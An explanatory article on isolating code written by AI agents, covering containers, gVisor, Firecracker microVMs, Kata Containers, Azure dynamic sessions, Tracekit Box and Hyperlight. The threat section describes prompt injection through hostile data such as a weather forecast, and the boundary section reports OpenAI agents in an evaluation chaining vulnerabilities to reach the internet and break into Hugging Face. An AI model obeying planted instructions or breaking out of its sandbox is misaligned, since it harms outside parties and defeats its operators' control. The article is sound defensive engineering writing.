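# Running code written by AI agents in isolation: hypervisor sandboxes, dynamic sessions and Kata containers

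## Code written by an agent, and the kinds of boundary put around it

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, then lets the model call tools until it determines that the goal is met. One of the most useful tools runs code. The model writes a short program or shell command, and the agent executes it, often without anyone reading it first. The agent then returns the output to the model, which picks the next step.

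Developers who worry that an agent's code may be faulty or hostile run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can touch. Some sandboxes rely on the operating system to restrict an ordinary program. Others give the code a virtual machine, in effect a separate computer that software creates with help from the processor. Sandboxes of this second kind go by several names, including hypervisor sandboxes, dynamic sessions and Kata Containers, though the three have much in common.

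### From question to chart

*Even simpler to Safely Execute AI-generated Code with Azure Container Apps Dynamic Sessions* (Jan-Kalis, 2026) describes a sample travel agent that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A user asks for a chart comparing the weather in Miami and Tokyo. The agent fetches the weather data and asks OpenAI's GPT-4o for Python code to draw the chart. It scans the reply for a few forbidden imports, such as the module that starts other programs. Then it adds lines that load the data and sends the program over the web to a dynamic session, a short-lived environment that Azure provides on request. The session runs the program, which saves the chart as an image on the session's own disk, and the agent downloads the image for the user.

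This sample ends with the picture. More commonly, the printed output and any error messages go back to the model, which corrects its code and tries again. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this simple loop accounts for "a surprising fraction of real-world agent deployments". The loop also affects security. Podala Narasimha (2026) explains in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence which tool the model calls next and with what arguments.

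The sample's protection comes mainly from where the code runs, rather than from the scan for forbidden imports. The scan searches for fixed strings, so it catches careless code but misses a Python program that builds a module's name at run time and loads the module that way.

### Four ways the program can do harm

The model may make a mistake. Jan-Kalis gives the example of a model that writes `import os; os.remove('/')`. That line would fail because `os.remove` can't delete directories, but a model can just as easily use another Python function that deletes whole directory trees.

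The model may also follow instructions that someone hid in the data it read, an attack known as prompt injection. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and do not reliably tell them apart. Podala Narasimha, who writes about agents that administer computer clusters, says an attacker could plant such text in a log line, a support ticket, a web page or the description of a third-party tool. In the weather example, anyone who controlled the weather service could add an instruction to the forecast, and the model might then write a chart program that also carries out that instruction.

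Agents also run code that the model did not write. Generated programs import libraries, and an agent may install a missing one from a public registry without asking. The library runs with the same rights as the program that loads it. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install the package. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) includes malware that arrives this way among the standard risks of coding agents. *Hardening OpenClaw on AKS* (jianshn, 2026) describes a similar risk in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users extend with add-ons called skills. If the agent runs directly on a machine, one malicious skill can take over that machine.

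Finally, the user may mean harm. A service that runs code on request will also run hostile code. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* lists code from end users and code from language models as the two main cases for isolation. An employee with few permissions might also use a company's agent to do what the employee is not allowed to do directly.

The cause of an agent's misbehaviour hardly matters to the design of the boundary. Podala Narasimha assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent from the start, and argues that the model "is not a security boundary" because training, system prompts and input filters make misbehaviour less likely but cannot rule it out, and attackers can search for the cases where they fail. Prasakis likewise treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside its sandbox, whatever made it hostile. This assumption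 is far too pessimistic for most requests, but it is sensible because a boundary that holds against a deliberate attack will also hold against a mistake.

### What needs protecting

Running code written by an agent can put four things at risk. The first is the host, the machine that runs the code, including its files and software. The second is the other tenants, the customers or users whose programs and data are on the same machine. The third is credentials, the keys and tokens that programs use to prove their identity to other services. The fourth is the network, both the private systems the code can reach and the wider internet.

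As jianshn notes, an attacker who takes over a host in a cluster can read the access tokens and registry passwords stored there and use them to move on to other machines. Sometimes the attacker can get a token without escaping the environment where the generated code runs, because an administrator or a default setting has already put one there.

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries around a sandbox. The "south boundary" lies between the sandbox and its host, and it keeps the code from installing malware or deleting files on the host. The "north boundary" lies between the sandbox and every other machine. It keeps data inside the sandbox from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. Prasakis illustrates the north boundary with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, chained several vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a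 company that hosts AI models. A virtual machine strengthens the south boundary but on its own does almost nothing for the north one, because even if the virtual machine is perfectly sealed from its host, code inside it can still send out a customer list if it has a copy and an open internet connection.

### How many users run any sandbox

Not very many users of AI coding agents run them in a sandbox, according to the one survey to hand, which is a rough one. Prasakis collected 80 responses through an online Google form. Of the 68 respondents who used AI coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox at the time, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so.

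The respondents came from the author's professional network, a startup community in Zurich and the forums of the Georgia Institute of Technology. About a third of the agent users worked in security. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about eleven percentage points, and this sample was far from random. Prasakis calls the results anecdotal and suspects that the true share is much lower, since security people presumably use sandboxes more than others.

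However, some of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox may have been using one without counting it, since 7 of them said that the protection built into their coding agent was enough. This depends on the product and its settings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that as of July 2026 Claude Code, which 59 of the 68 used, had a sandbox that users had to switch on themselves. Aider and OpenClaw had none and ran commands directly on the user's machine.

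Of the 35 non-users, 21 had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort (respondents could choose several reasons). The 33 who had tried one most often complained about setting up tools and logins again, getting network ports to work, and sharing files with the host.

### Processes, kernels and ordinary containers

A process is a running program with its own area of memory. On its own, it can do little except calculate. To open a file, send data over the network or start another process, it must send a request to the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory, files, devices and processes. These requests are called system calls, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. When the chart program saves its picture, it makes system calls to create a file, write the bytes and close the file, and the kernel checks each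 time whether the process has permission.

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and resources but shares the host's kernel. Agent-generated code usually runs in one. In the most common arrangement, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the agent starts a fresh container with the widely used tool Docker, runs the code in it and then destroys the container. Many companies use Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods. A pod is one or more containers that run together on one machine, and it is the smallest unit that Kubernetes assigns to a machine.

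Linux has no single feature that makes a container. Container software combines several, and three of them do most of the work.

Namespaces change what a process can see. A namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have "their own isolated instance" of it (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*). In a container with its own namespace for process numbers, the first program sees itself as process 1 and cannot see processes outside the container. Other namespaces isolate the directory tree, network devices and ports, and user accounts.

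Control groups, or cgroups, cap the processor time and memory that a group of processes can use, so an endless loop in a generated program slows only its own container.

System-call filters, which Linux provides through a mechanism called seccomp, restrict which system calls a process can make. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of the 300-odd system calls, and its documentation describes it as "moderately protective". The filter is mild because a stricter one would break ordinary programs. Kubernetes runs pods with no filter unless the cluster's operator or the pod's configuration enables the container software's default one.

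These controls share a weakness, because the kernel that enforces them is the same one the contained program makes system calls to. Red Hat, which sells container software, concedes that its additional controls also operate on a shared host kernel, and considers this fine for most workloads but not for untrusted code. If the kernel has a defect in how it handles a permitted system call, a program in a container may be able to exploit it by making that call with carefully chosen arguments, or from several threads at once to trigger a race condition. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux defect in which a race condition gave the attacker control over a page of memory that belonged to the system. An attacker who gains control of the kernel this way is no longer restricted by namespaces, cgroups or filters, since the kernel implements all of them, and can also reach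 every other container on the machine, since they share that kernel.

Not every kernel defect is this serious, and many attacks need no defect at all. jianshn lists careless settings that give an attacker direct control of the host, such as running a container in privileged mode or giving it access to the host's directories or the socket that controls Docker. An operator can avoid these settings, but not defects that nobody has found yet.

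### A kernel written as an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, takes a middle way between the ordinary container and the virtual machine. It puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel, and this second kernel runs as an ordinary program. Its name is the Sentry. When a process in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry answers it.

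gVisor's developers explain this with two cases. A process asks for its own process number. The Sentry keeps its own table of the processes in the sandbox, looks up the number and returns it, and the host's kernel receives no request. Or a process reads from a pipe, a channel through which another process in the sandbox sends it data, and has to wait because nothing has arrived. Here the Sentry may need the host's help to put the reader to sleep and wake it again, so it makes a system call of its own. It never forwards the container's call, and the container has no way to choose the arguments that reach the host. A companion process, the Gofer, manages the container's files and passes the Sentry only those that the configuration allows.

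There are two ways to intercept system calls. The default, Systrap, catches them with the Linux filter mechanism and redirects them to the Sentry. It doesn't need the processor's virtualization features, so it also works well inside a rented cloud machine. The alternative uses those features through KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

To break out, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel through the few system calls that the Sentry may make. The Sentry is written in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits, and it shares no code with Linux, so the same defect is unlikely to exist in both. This is the developers' own argument, but the reasoning is sound. However, because the Sentry has to reimplement Linux, a program cannot use any feature that the Sentry lacks. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a rival sandbox, cites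 build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls as a case where gVisor reduces both compatibility and speed.

gVisor also leaves some attacks alone. It gives no protection against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from the timing and behaviour of the processor. Nor does it stop hostile code from misusing files or connections that the operator deliberately gave it. A virtual machine does not solve either problem.

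gVisor's own documentation is mixed on whether gVisor is weaker than a virtual machine. Its introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", while its *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself. A virtual machine needs software on the host to imitate disks and network cards, and that software can be more complicated than a simple system call and can have its own defects. How much of the host the guest can reach matters more than what the boundary is called.

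### Three products, one kind of wall

A hypervisor is software that uses processor features to run several virtual machines on one computer and keep their memory separate. The computer underneath is the host, and whatever runs inside a virtual machine is the guest. Each guest has its own kernel, so agent-generated code that takes over the kernel controls only that guest. To reach the host, it must still get through the hypervisor or the program that supplies the virtual devices.

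A hypervisor sandbox runs each piece of untrusted work in its own virtual machine. This is usually a microVM, a virtual machine with few virtual devices that starts fast and uses little memory. One example is Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, or Azure Sandboxes for short. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* describes each sandbox as a microVM with its own kernel, which a developer can start, stop, save to disk and copy by command. E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, builds similar ones on Firecracker, the program that Amazon wrote to run microVMs.

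With dynamic sessions, developers do not manage the machines that run the code. The developer sets up a pool once, and Azure keeps environments ready in it. The application then sends each piece of code with a session identifier, which is a string such as a conversation number. If a session with that identifier is running, Azure runs the code there; otherwise it allocates a new session from the pool. After a period without use, Azure destroys the session and everything in it. Microsoft isolates every code interpreter session with its own hypervisor, Hyper-V.

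Kata Containers is open-source software for people who already run Kubernetes. It runs each pod in its own virtual machine, while Kubernetes manages it like any other pod. On Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), the feature is called Pod Sandboxing. Microsoft says that an existing deployment needs one more line in its configuration, which selects a runtime class, the setting that determines which software runs the pod. Containers in the same pod share a guest kernel that no other pod uses.

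The three Azure products all use a hypervisor for isolation. "Session" and "pod" are names for what the operator allocates and manages, and do not imply weaker isolation than "sandbox". The products differ in what each virtual machine contains, how long it runs, who manages it and what it is allowed to access. The word "sandbox" does not always mean a virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project that adds sandboxes for agents to Kubernetes clusters, uses ordinary containers on the shared kernel by default. On AKS, a sandbox gets its own virtual machine only if its configuration selects the Kata runtime class.

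## How a hypervisor sandbox confines a program

When the chart program saves its picture in an ordinary container, its system calls go to the host's kernel. In a hypervisor sandbox, they go to a guest kernel that serves only that sandbox. The host does little until the guest kernel has to use something outside the sandbox, such as a disk or a network card.

On Linux, two pieces of host software make this work. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, switches the processor into and out of the guest. The virtual machine monitor (VMM) is an ordinary program on the host that sets up the guest's memory and imitates its devices. Firecracker is a VMM, and so is QEMU, an older and much larger program that can imitate a whole PC.

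### Guest mode and the second address table

A processor runs programs in user mode and the kernel in kernel mode, and only code in kernel mode can control memory and devices. Processors with virtualization features add a guest mode, which has its own user and kernel levels. The guest kernel runs at the kernel level of guest mode, where it can start processes, arrange their memory and handle their system calls directly on the processor at nearly full speed, but it can't control the real machine.

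The VMM starts a guest by calling KVM to run a virtual processor. KVM loads the guest's registers and switches the processor to guest mode. The processor stays in that mode until the guest attempts an operation it isn't allowed to perform alone, or until the host needs the processor back. The processor then makes a switch called a VM exit, in which it saves the guest's registers, records the reason for the exit and returns to KVM.

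One of the instructions that cause an exit reads which features the processor has. KVM supplies the result from a list that the VMM provided, and the guest continues as if the result had come from the processor. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which presents Amazon's VMM, mentions that this lets an operator make a mixed fleet of servers look identical to guests. KVM handles many exits itself and passes others, mainly those that concern virtual devices, to the VMM.

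The guest kernel may be hostile, so the hardware must also limit which memory it can reach. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor looks up in page tables to find the real location. In a virtual machine, it first uses the guest kernel's page tables to turn a program's address into a guest physical address. It then uses a second set of tables, which KVM controls, to turn that into a location in the machine's memory. Two guests can both write to guest physical address 1,048,576, and the second tables will map it to a different location for each guest. A guest kernel can put any guest physical address in its own page tables, but if the second tables have no entry for that address, the access causes a VM exit.

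The sandbox protects the host from the guest, but not the reverse. The guest's memory is part of the VMM's own memory, so the VMM and anyone who controls the host can read all of it.

The tables also don't block side channels through the processor's caches, which programs on the same machine share. Agache and colleagues recommend precautions such as turning off hyperthreading, which lets two threads share one processor core, and not letting guests share identical pages of memory. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues add in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* that Firecracker runs its virtual devices in the same host process as the guest, on another thread, and that some Spectre-type attacks work inside a single process. They think this matters less in practice because each guest has its own copy of the device code.

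### A file write and a network packet

Firecracker's disk and network card follow virtio, an open standard for virtual devices. A virtio driver in the guest puts requests in a queue in guest memory and then notifies the device, rather than operating emulated hardware register by register. When the chart program saves its picture, the write takes the following path. In every step that begins "on the host", host software handles data that the guest controls.

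1. In the guest, the program calls `write`. The guest kernel checks permissions and copies the bytes into its cache, and its file system picks the disk blocks that will hold them.
2. In the guest, the disk driver adds a request to the queue, which gives the position on the disk and the addresses and lengths of the data. It then writes to the device's notification address.
3. On the host, KVM takes over, because no memory lies behind that address and the write causes a VM exit. KVM works out which address the guest wrote to, matches it to a device and wakes the VMM.
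4. On the host, the VMM reads the request out of guest memory. It must check that the data lies within the guest's memory and that the request does not run past the end of the disk. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can put any values here, and can even change them while the VMM is reading.
5. On the host, the VMM makes a system call to write the bytes into the file that stores the virtual disk. The host's kernel carries out the call with bytes, and a position in the file, that came from the guest. The VMM then reports the result at an address in guest memory that the guest also supplied.

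Mistakes happen in the fourth step. According to the release notes for Firecracker 1.14.4, a guest could send the virtual random-number device a request that made the VMM allocate more host memory than the guest had provided. The fix caps each request at 64 KiB.

The host's kernel never has to interpret the picture or even keep track of it as a file. Agache and colleagues designed Firecracker to offer the guest only a virtual disk because file systems are large and complex. Sharing a host directory would be more convenient, but the host's file-system code would then have to process the guest's file names, links and permissions. An operator who later mounts the disk on the host to fetch the results loses some of this benefit, since the host's file system must then read structures that a hostile guest may have written.

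A network packet follows the same route as far as the VMM. When the program sends a weather request, for example, the guest kernel wraps it in TCP, IP and Ethernet headers. The network driver queues the packet and sends a notification, which causes a VM exit. KVM wakes the VMM, which reads the packet from guest memory and checks it against a rate limit. Firecracker enforces such limits on the host because a hostile guest could ignore limits set inside the guest. The VMM then writes the packet to a TAP device, a virtual network interface on the host.

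From there the host's kernel treats the packet as if it had arrived over a cable. It reads the headers, applies firewall rules and forwards the packet. A hostile guest kernel can put anything in those headers, so the host's network code has to parse data the attacker chose, whereas the disk path only copies bytes. Network access therefore exposes more of the host than disk access does, even before considering where the packet goes.

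### What a microVM leaves out

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' functions on demand. Lambda originally ran each customer's functions in separate containers, inside virtual machines that no other customer shared. Agache and colleagues wanted to run every function in its own virtual machine, with thousands on one server, and found QEMU too heavy for this. QEMU had over 1.4 million lines of code, emulated more than 40 devices and needed up to 270 different system calls from the host.

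In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The only devices the paper lists are a virtual disk (about 1,400 lines), a network card, a serial port (about 250) and part of a keyboard controller (fewer than 50). Firecracker has no USB, sound or video. Instead of using a BIOS, the firmware that starts an ordinary PC, it loads a Linux kernel straight into guest memory. It could not start Windows without major changes or move a running guest to another server. Hyperlight, described below, goes further by omitting the guest operating system.

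Leaving out devices makes the guest safer to run because every virtual device is host code that reads requests from the guest. In a full virtual machine, an attacker can send requests to a sound card that nobody uses, and one mistake in its code may let the attacker take over the VMM.

Even a device as simple as the serial port needs some care. Firecracker writes the text that a guest sends to its serial port to the Firecracker process's own output on the host. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* warn operators to handle this output properly, because a guest that prints endlessly could otherwise fill the host's disk with logs. Firecracker 1.16.0, released in June 2026, added an optional rate limit for this output.

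The paper lists PCI, the standard way for a PC to find and connect devices, among the things Firecracker leaves out, but version 1.13.0 added optional support for it. A serious defect soon turned up in the new code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the defect could let a guest with root privileges crash the VMM and, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host.

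A small VMM still depends on a large kernel. KVM adds about 120,000 lines to Linux, more than twice the size of Firecracker, and Firecracker also leaves scheduling, memory management and disk access to Linux. Agache and colleagues accept that this increases the amount of code they must trust. They cite research that found only 3% of Linux kernel bugs in frequently used code, and say that in their experience a VMM mostly uses that code. The argument is plausible, but they give no measurements of how much a VMM relies on frequently used code.

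### The jailer

An attacker who takes over the VMM controls an ordinary process on the host. Firecracker runs one VMM process for each microVM, and a companion program, the jailer, restricts that process before the guest starts.

The jailer uses the same Linux features as a container. It moves the VMM into a directory tree that contains little more than the Firecracker program, the TAP device and the guest's own disk file. It also gives the VMM its own namespaces for processes and networking and removes its administrator rights. In the version that Agache and colleagues describe, a filter allowed only 24 system calls and checked their arguments. One of those calls carries device-control commands, and the filter allowed 30 of these, including 22 that KVM's interface needs.

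Such a strict filter is practical here because it applies to a single program that its developers know fully, while the untrusted code makes its system calls to the guest kernel. According to the Firecracker documentation, Firecracker now installs the filters itself, on each thread, just before guest code runs. The jailer still provides the other restrictions.

AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a security bulletin about a defect in the jailer, describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case a user escapes from the microVM.

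### What the published figures measure

Firecracker's developers report that a microVM boots in 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. These figures appear in the 2020 paper and were still on the project's home page, *Secure and fast microVMs for serverless computing*, in a copy from December 2025.

An early version of the Firecracker specification sets out the conditions for the first two. The guest has 2 processors, 256 MiB of memory and a Linux kernel tuned for Firecracker, and the host is a whole physical server with hyperthreading turned off. The measured time runs from when Firecracker receives the command to start the guest until the guest kernel launches its first program. It excludes the time to start Firecracker itself, typically 12 milliseconds but sometimes as much as 60, and everything after the first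 program starts, such as loading Python.

Agache and colleagues ran a separate benchmark with a guest that had one processor, 256 MB of memory, no network card and a first program that only signalled that it had started. When they booted 1,000 such guests, 50 at a time, 99% were up within 146 milliseconds of the start command. Adding a network card lengthened the boot by about 20 milliseconds, and using the standard Ubuntu kernel lengthened it by 900, partly because that kernel searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. The paper's summary gives a boot time of "as little as 150ms" for a production kernel and software, rather than 125 milliseconds.

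Even a 125-millisecond boot is too slow for Lambda when a user is waiting, so each server keeps a few microVMs booted in advance. The number of spares it needs is the rate of new requests times the boot time, so one spare is enough for eight new microVMs per second.

Agache and colleagues calculated memory overhead by subtracting the memory assigned to the guest from the memory of the VMM process, and got about 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU. These figures exclude the guest kernel and its caches, which use memory assigned to the guest. An operator who replaces containers with microVMs also needs memory for a kernel in each one.

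The paper also reports that Firecracker had slow disk and network access. With 4 kB reads that bypassed the guest's cache, a guest made about 13,000 reads per second on a disk capable of more than 340,000, because Firecracker processed disk requests one at a time. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host itself. Amazon expected to improve both. Neither limit matters much to an agent that draws charts, but the slow disk might delay a build that reads thousands of small files.

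### Cloud Hypervisor and Microsoft's hypervisor

Cloud Hypervisor, a VMM that began at Intel, shares much of its code with Firecracker but suits a wider range of work. It can run Windows guests and add processors, memory or devices to a running guest. In Amazon's tests it needed about 13 MB per guest, and it booted slightly faster than Firecracker when guests started one at a time and slightly slower when 50 started together. *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor*, by the cloud hosting company Northflank, notes that each project publishes boot times from its own tests, so those figures do not show which is faster. It also notes that Cloud Hypervisor can use Microsoft's hypervisor instead of KVM. KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel, while Microsoft's hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, underneath every operating system on the machine. One privileged operating system on top of it manages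 the other virtual machines and helps supply their devices. Ordinary host software therefore still has to check and handle a guest's disk and network requests, as it does on Linux.

### One virtual machine for each job

Besides a VMM, a sandbox for agents needs a way to put the agent's files into the guest, start commands there and bring back the results. Each of these tasks needs a channel across the isolation boundary. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that keeps those channels to a minimum.

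Tracekit Box starts a new Firecracker microVM for every job, such as fixing a failing test, and stops it after an hour by default. The microVM has no network card. It communicates with the host only through vsock, a virtio device that carries streams of bytes between a guest and its host without network addresses or packets. On the host, the vsock device appears as a local socket, and the Tracekit Box daemon, a background program, serves three numbered ports on it:

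| Port | Who connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | host to guest | commands to run, file transfers and shutdown, in messages of at most 1 MiB |
| 1025 | guest to host | web requests, which go to a proxy on the host |
| 1026 | guest to host | start-up settings, which the host sends once before closing the port |

The microVM has three disks. The first, which Tracekit Box builds from a public container image, contains the operating system and tools. The guest can only read this disk, and anything it writes outside the workspace stays in memory and disappears with the microVM. The second, also read-only, holds a copy of the user's project without its Git history or credential files such as `.env`. The third starts empty and collects every change the agent makes to the project. When the job ends, a program inside the guest turns the third disk's contents into a patch and sends it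 to the host, so the host doesn't need to mount a disk that the agent has written to.

That program also runs the agent's commands, but the host treats it as hostile because an agent with root privileges could replace it. The daemon limits the size of each message, parses it strictly and checks every file path. Lambda has a comparable link between each microVM and the host process that manages it, and Agache and colleagues call its protocol important for security. The link uses an ordinary network connection because Lambda's microVMs already had networking and Amazon preferred not to add another device.

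With the network card removed, the host's kernel no longer parses the guest's packets, but the proxy on the host now has to read the guest's web requests. The proxy is new and has a much shorter track record than the Linux network code. Ghosh tested the code that faces the guest with fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, and found nine defects. Six were in the proxy, and the worst could have sent a user's credential to the wrong website. Ghosh fixed all nine, and none would have let the guest run code on the host. The proxy's rules about addresses and credentials, discussed below, affect what the agent can reach more than how well it is isolated.

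All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on a machine with KVM, including one that confirmed the guest had no network interface except the internal loopback. The whole test took 28.5 seconds, including the image download and the boot, but Ghosh did not measure boot time separately. Nobody has yet tested the sandbox with a capable agent instructed to escape.

The first release also runs Firecracker without the jailer, although Firecracker's production guidance lists the jailer as "highly recommended". Firecracker's built-in filter still applies, but the VMM runs under the same user account as the daemon, which accepts instructions from any process under that account. An attacker who took over the VMM might therefore be able to start new boxes or approve the agent's blocked connections.

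## A virtual machine for each function call: Hyperlight

Tracekit Box boots a Linux kernel for every job, which is reasonable for a job that may last an hour. For a program that adds up a few orders and exits, booting the kernel can take longer than running the program. Hyperlight, an open-source library from Microsoft's Azure engineers, runs programs without a guest kernel. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Hyperlight* (2024), it gives the guest only a block of memory and a virtual processor, with no virtual devices.

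Microsoft has since handed Hyperlight to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that looks after open-source cloud software. The library has not reached version 1.0, and its developers warn that upgrades will sometimes break existing code.

### Calling a function in another machine

Unlike Firecracker, Hyperlight is a library, so the application that wants to run untrusted code loads it and acts as the virtual machine monitor itself. On Linux it can use KVM, and it also works with Microsoft's hypervisor. The developers give a small example in which the guest greets the user and names the day of the week:

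1. The application names a guest program, and Hyperlight allocates memory for it. No virtual machine is running yet.
2. The application registers a host function, `GetWeekday`, which the guest may call. Without such functions, a guest can only send text for the host to print.
3. Hyperlight starts the virtual machine and runs the guest's setup code.
4. The application calls the guest's function `SayHello` with the argument "World". Hyperlight writes the call into memory that host and guest share, then tells the hypervisor to run the virtual processor.
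5. The guest needs the weekday, so it asks for `GetWeekday`, which causes a VM exit. The application runs that function and returns "Monday", and the guest continues.
6. The guest returns "Hello, World! Today is Monday." and stops.

Whatever the guest leaves in memory is still there at the next call. An application that serves several users can take a snapshot of the memory after step 3 and restore it after each call, which takes less work than building a new virtual machine.

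Hyperlight's threat model, set out in *Security*, assumes the guest is malicious. The guest can reach only the memory Hyperlight allocated for it in advance. It has no devices, so the host doesn't have to process disk requests or network packets, which were the risky steps in Firecracker. The host still has to read the guest's messages and run the functions that the application registered.

The drawback of building the monitor into the application is that an attacker who exploited a defect in Hyperlight's host code would have access to the application's memory and credentials, unless the developer had put the part that runs Hyperlight in a separate process. With Firecracker, the attacker would land in a process that the jailer had restricted.

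### What goes missing with the kernel

Without a guest kernel, a program can't open a file, connect to a server or start another process. Hyperlight's *How code is run inside a VM* lists virtual networking and a virtual file system among the features of other platforms that Hyperlight lacks.

Most existing software won't run either, because it expects an operating system. Hyperlight's developers rule out ordinary container images and executables. A guest has to be written in Rust or C and compiled with Hyperlight's guest library. The library performs a few kernel tasks, such as managing memory and handling processor errors. This may be why Microsoft's announcement describes guests as containing a "specialized kernel" while the project's own description says there is no kernel.

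The travel agent's chart program would fail on a bare Hyperlight guest before running its first line, because the guest has no Python interpreter. Even with an interpreter, the program would have nowhere to save the picture. Several methods can provide what the program needs, and each puts some work back on the host.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that many languages can compile to. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm* describes a guest that contains Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, so developers no longer need to compile their code specially for Hyperlight. Python and JavaScript work if the developer includes an interpreter. Wasmtime has its own sandbox, which an attacker would have to escape before attacking the virtual machine.

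WebAssembly programs request files and network connections through a standard set of interfaces called WASI. Hyperlight passes these requests to the application, which must carry them out. In Microsoft's example, the guest is a small server that echoes back whatever it receives over the network. When it requests a socket, code in the application opens a real one on the host. At release, developers had to write that code themselves, although Microsoft planned to supply defaults for some interfaces. heise's *Hyperlight meets WebAssembly* noted that the project was still experimental.

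**Nanvix** is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the essentials, from Microsoft's research division. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Nanvix* (2026) announced a version that runs inside a Hyperlight guest and offers more than 150 of the standard system calls that Unix-like systems share, so Python and JavaScript programs can run unchanged. Nanvix passes input and output to the host, which can allow, alter or block each call.

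Microsoft's sample code for this logs each attempt to open a file and then passes the guest's arguments to the host's system call. This is convenient, but the host's file-system code again has to process path names that the guest chose, a risk that Firecracker's design avoids. Microsoft addresses this by letting operators move the input and output code into a separate process or a second virtual machine.

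Between mid-February and early June 2026, Hyperlight archived the package that joined it to Nanvix, making the GitHub repository read-only. The package was still archived in September, and Hyperlight's repository list gives no reason. Nanvix is a separate project, and its page had current instructions for Linux and Windows in May, but the archived package is a poor basis for anything new.

The Hyperlight project now points developers who want to run Linux programs to Unikraft, another small kernel. Hyperlight's developers report that a Python guest with libraries such as pandas takes about three seconds to warm up. The software then saves a snapshot and restores it for every later run, which takes about 100 milliseconds each time. Firecracker takes about as long to boot, and that doesn't include starting Python. Files and networking are off until the operator enables them. Linux compatibility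 is still incomplete. For example, a program can read a file in a shared host directory but can't list the directory's contents.

### What took 0.0009 seconds

Hyperlight's best-known figure, an average response time of 0.0009 seconds, comes from a demonstration on stage at KubeCon, a conference for Kubernetes users, in November 2024. Microsoft's *Hyperlight* (2025) reports that a load-testing tool sent 1,000 requests to a small web server over five simultaneous connections. At that rate, the entire test lasted about a fifth of a second. The tool and the server ran on the same machine, and Microsoft does not specify its hardware.

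For each request, the server took a virtual machine from a pool and called a function inside it. The function called the host to print "Hello, World" and then returned. The server then reset the virtual machine's memory for reuse.

The server did nearly all the work of starting a sandbox before timing began. It had already created the virtual machines, loaded the guest program and set up the virtual processors. The guest was also a small compiled program, whereas an agent that writes Python needs an interpreter in the guest. The figure therefore shows that calling into a waiting virtual machine and back is very fast, but it gives little indication of how long a user would wait for a new one. The demonstration server could also build a virtual machine for each request and destroy it afterwards, but Microsoft gave no timing for that.

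Microsoft claimed in 2024 that Hyperlight could create a virtual machine in one to two milliseconds, compared with more than 120 for an optimized traditional virtual machine and less than 0.03 for a Wasmtime sandbox without a virtual machine. It did not describe the tests. The Nanvix announcement, also from Microsoft, gives a longer time for Hyperlight, in the "low tens of milliseconds". The teams may have counted different steps as part of creation. Anyone who depends on this number should measure it on their own hardware, with their own guest.

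### One program in place of many tool calls

An agent that uses tools in the ordinary way might need several steps to total every customer's orders. It would fetch the list of customers, then their orders, then the discounts and tax rates, returning to the model after each step. Each return takes time and uses tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for.

With CodeAct, the model instead writes one short program that calls the tools and prints the result. Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (April 2026) announced this option for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, with Hyperlight as the sandbox. The model gets a tool named `execute_code` to run its program, which can call the developer's functions through `call_tool`. The program runs in a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, so both Wasmtime's sandbox and the virtual machine isolate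 it.

Microsoft claims about 50% less latency and over 60% fewer tokens "in representative workloads". The numbers come from the company's own sample, in which an agent computes the total of all orders for each of eight users. The agent has five tools: three look up users, orders and discounts, another looks up tax rates, and the last computes the price of one order line. Finishing the task takes dozens of tool calls. Microsoft ran it both ways with the same model, tools, prompt and output format:

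| | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | 27.81 s | 6,890 |
| CodeAct | 13.23 s | 2,489 |
| Reduction | 52.4% | 63.9% |

These results come from one "recent run", with no repeats or measure of spread. The announcement doesn't name the model or report whether the totals were correct. The task suits CodeAct unusually well, and Microsoft advises against the method for agents that make only one or two tool calls per turn. The benefit would also be smaller with slow or I/O-heavy tools, because CodeAct reduces the time spent on model calls but doesn't make the tools run faster.

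The saving is plausible, but it comes mostly from making fewer requests to the model, and another sandbox that started quickly would probably give similar results. Hyperlight's own contribution is isolation with low enough overhead to use for every program.

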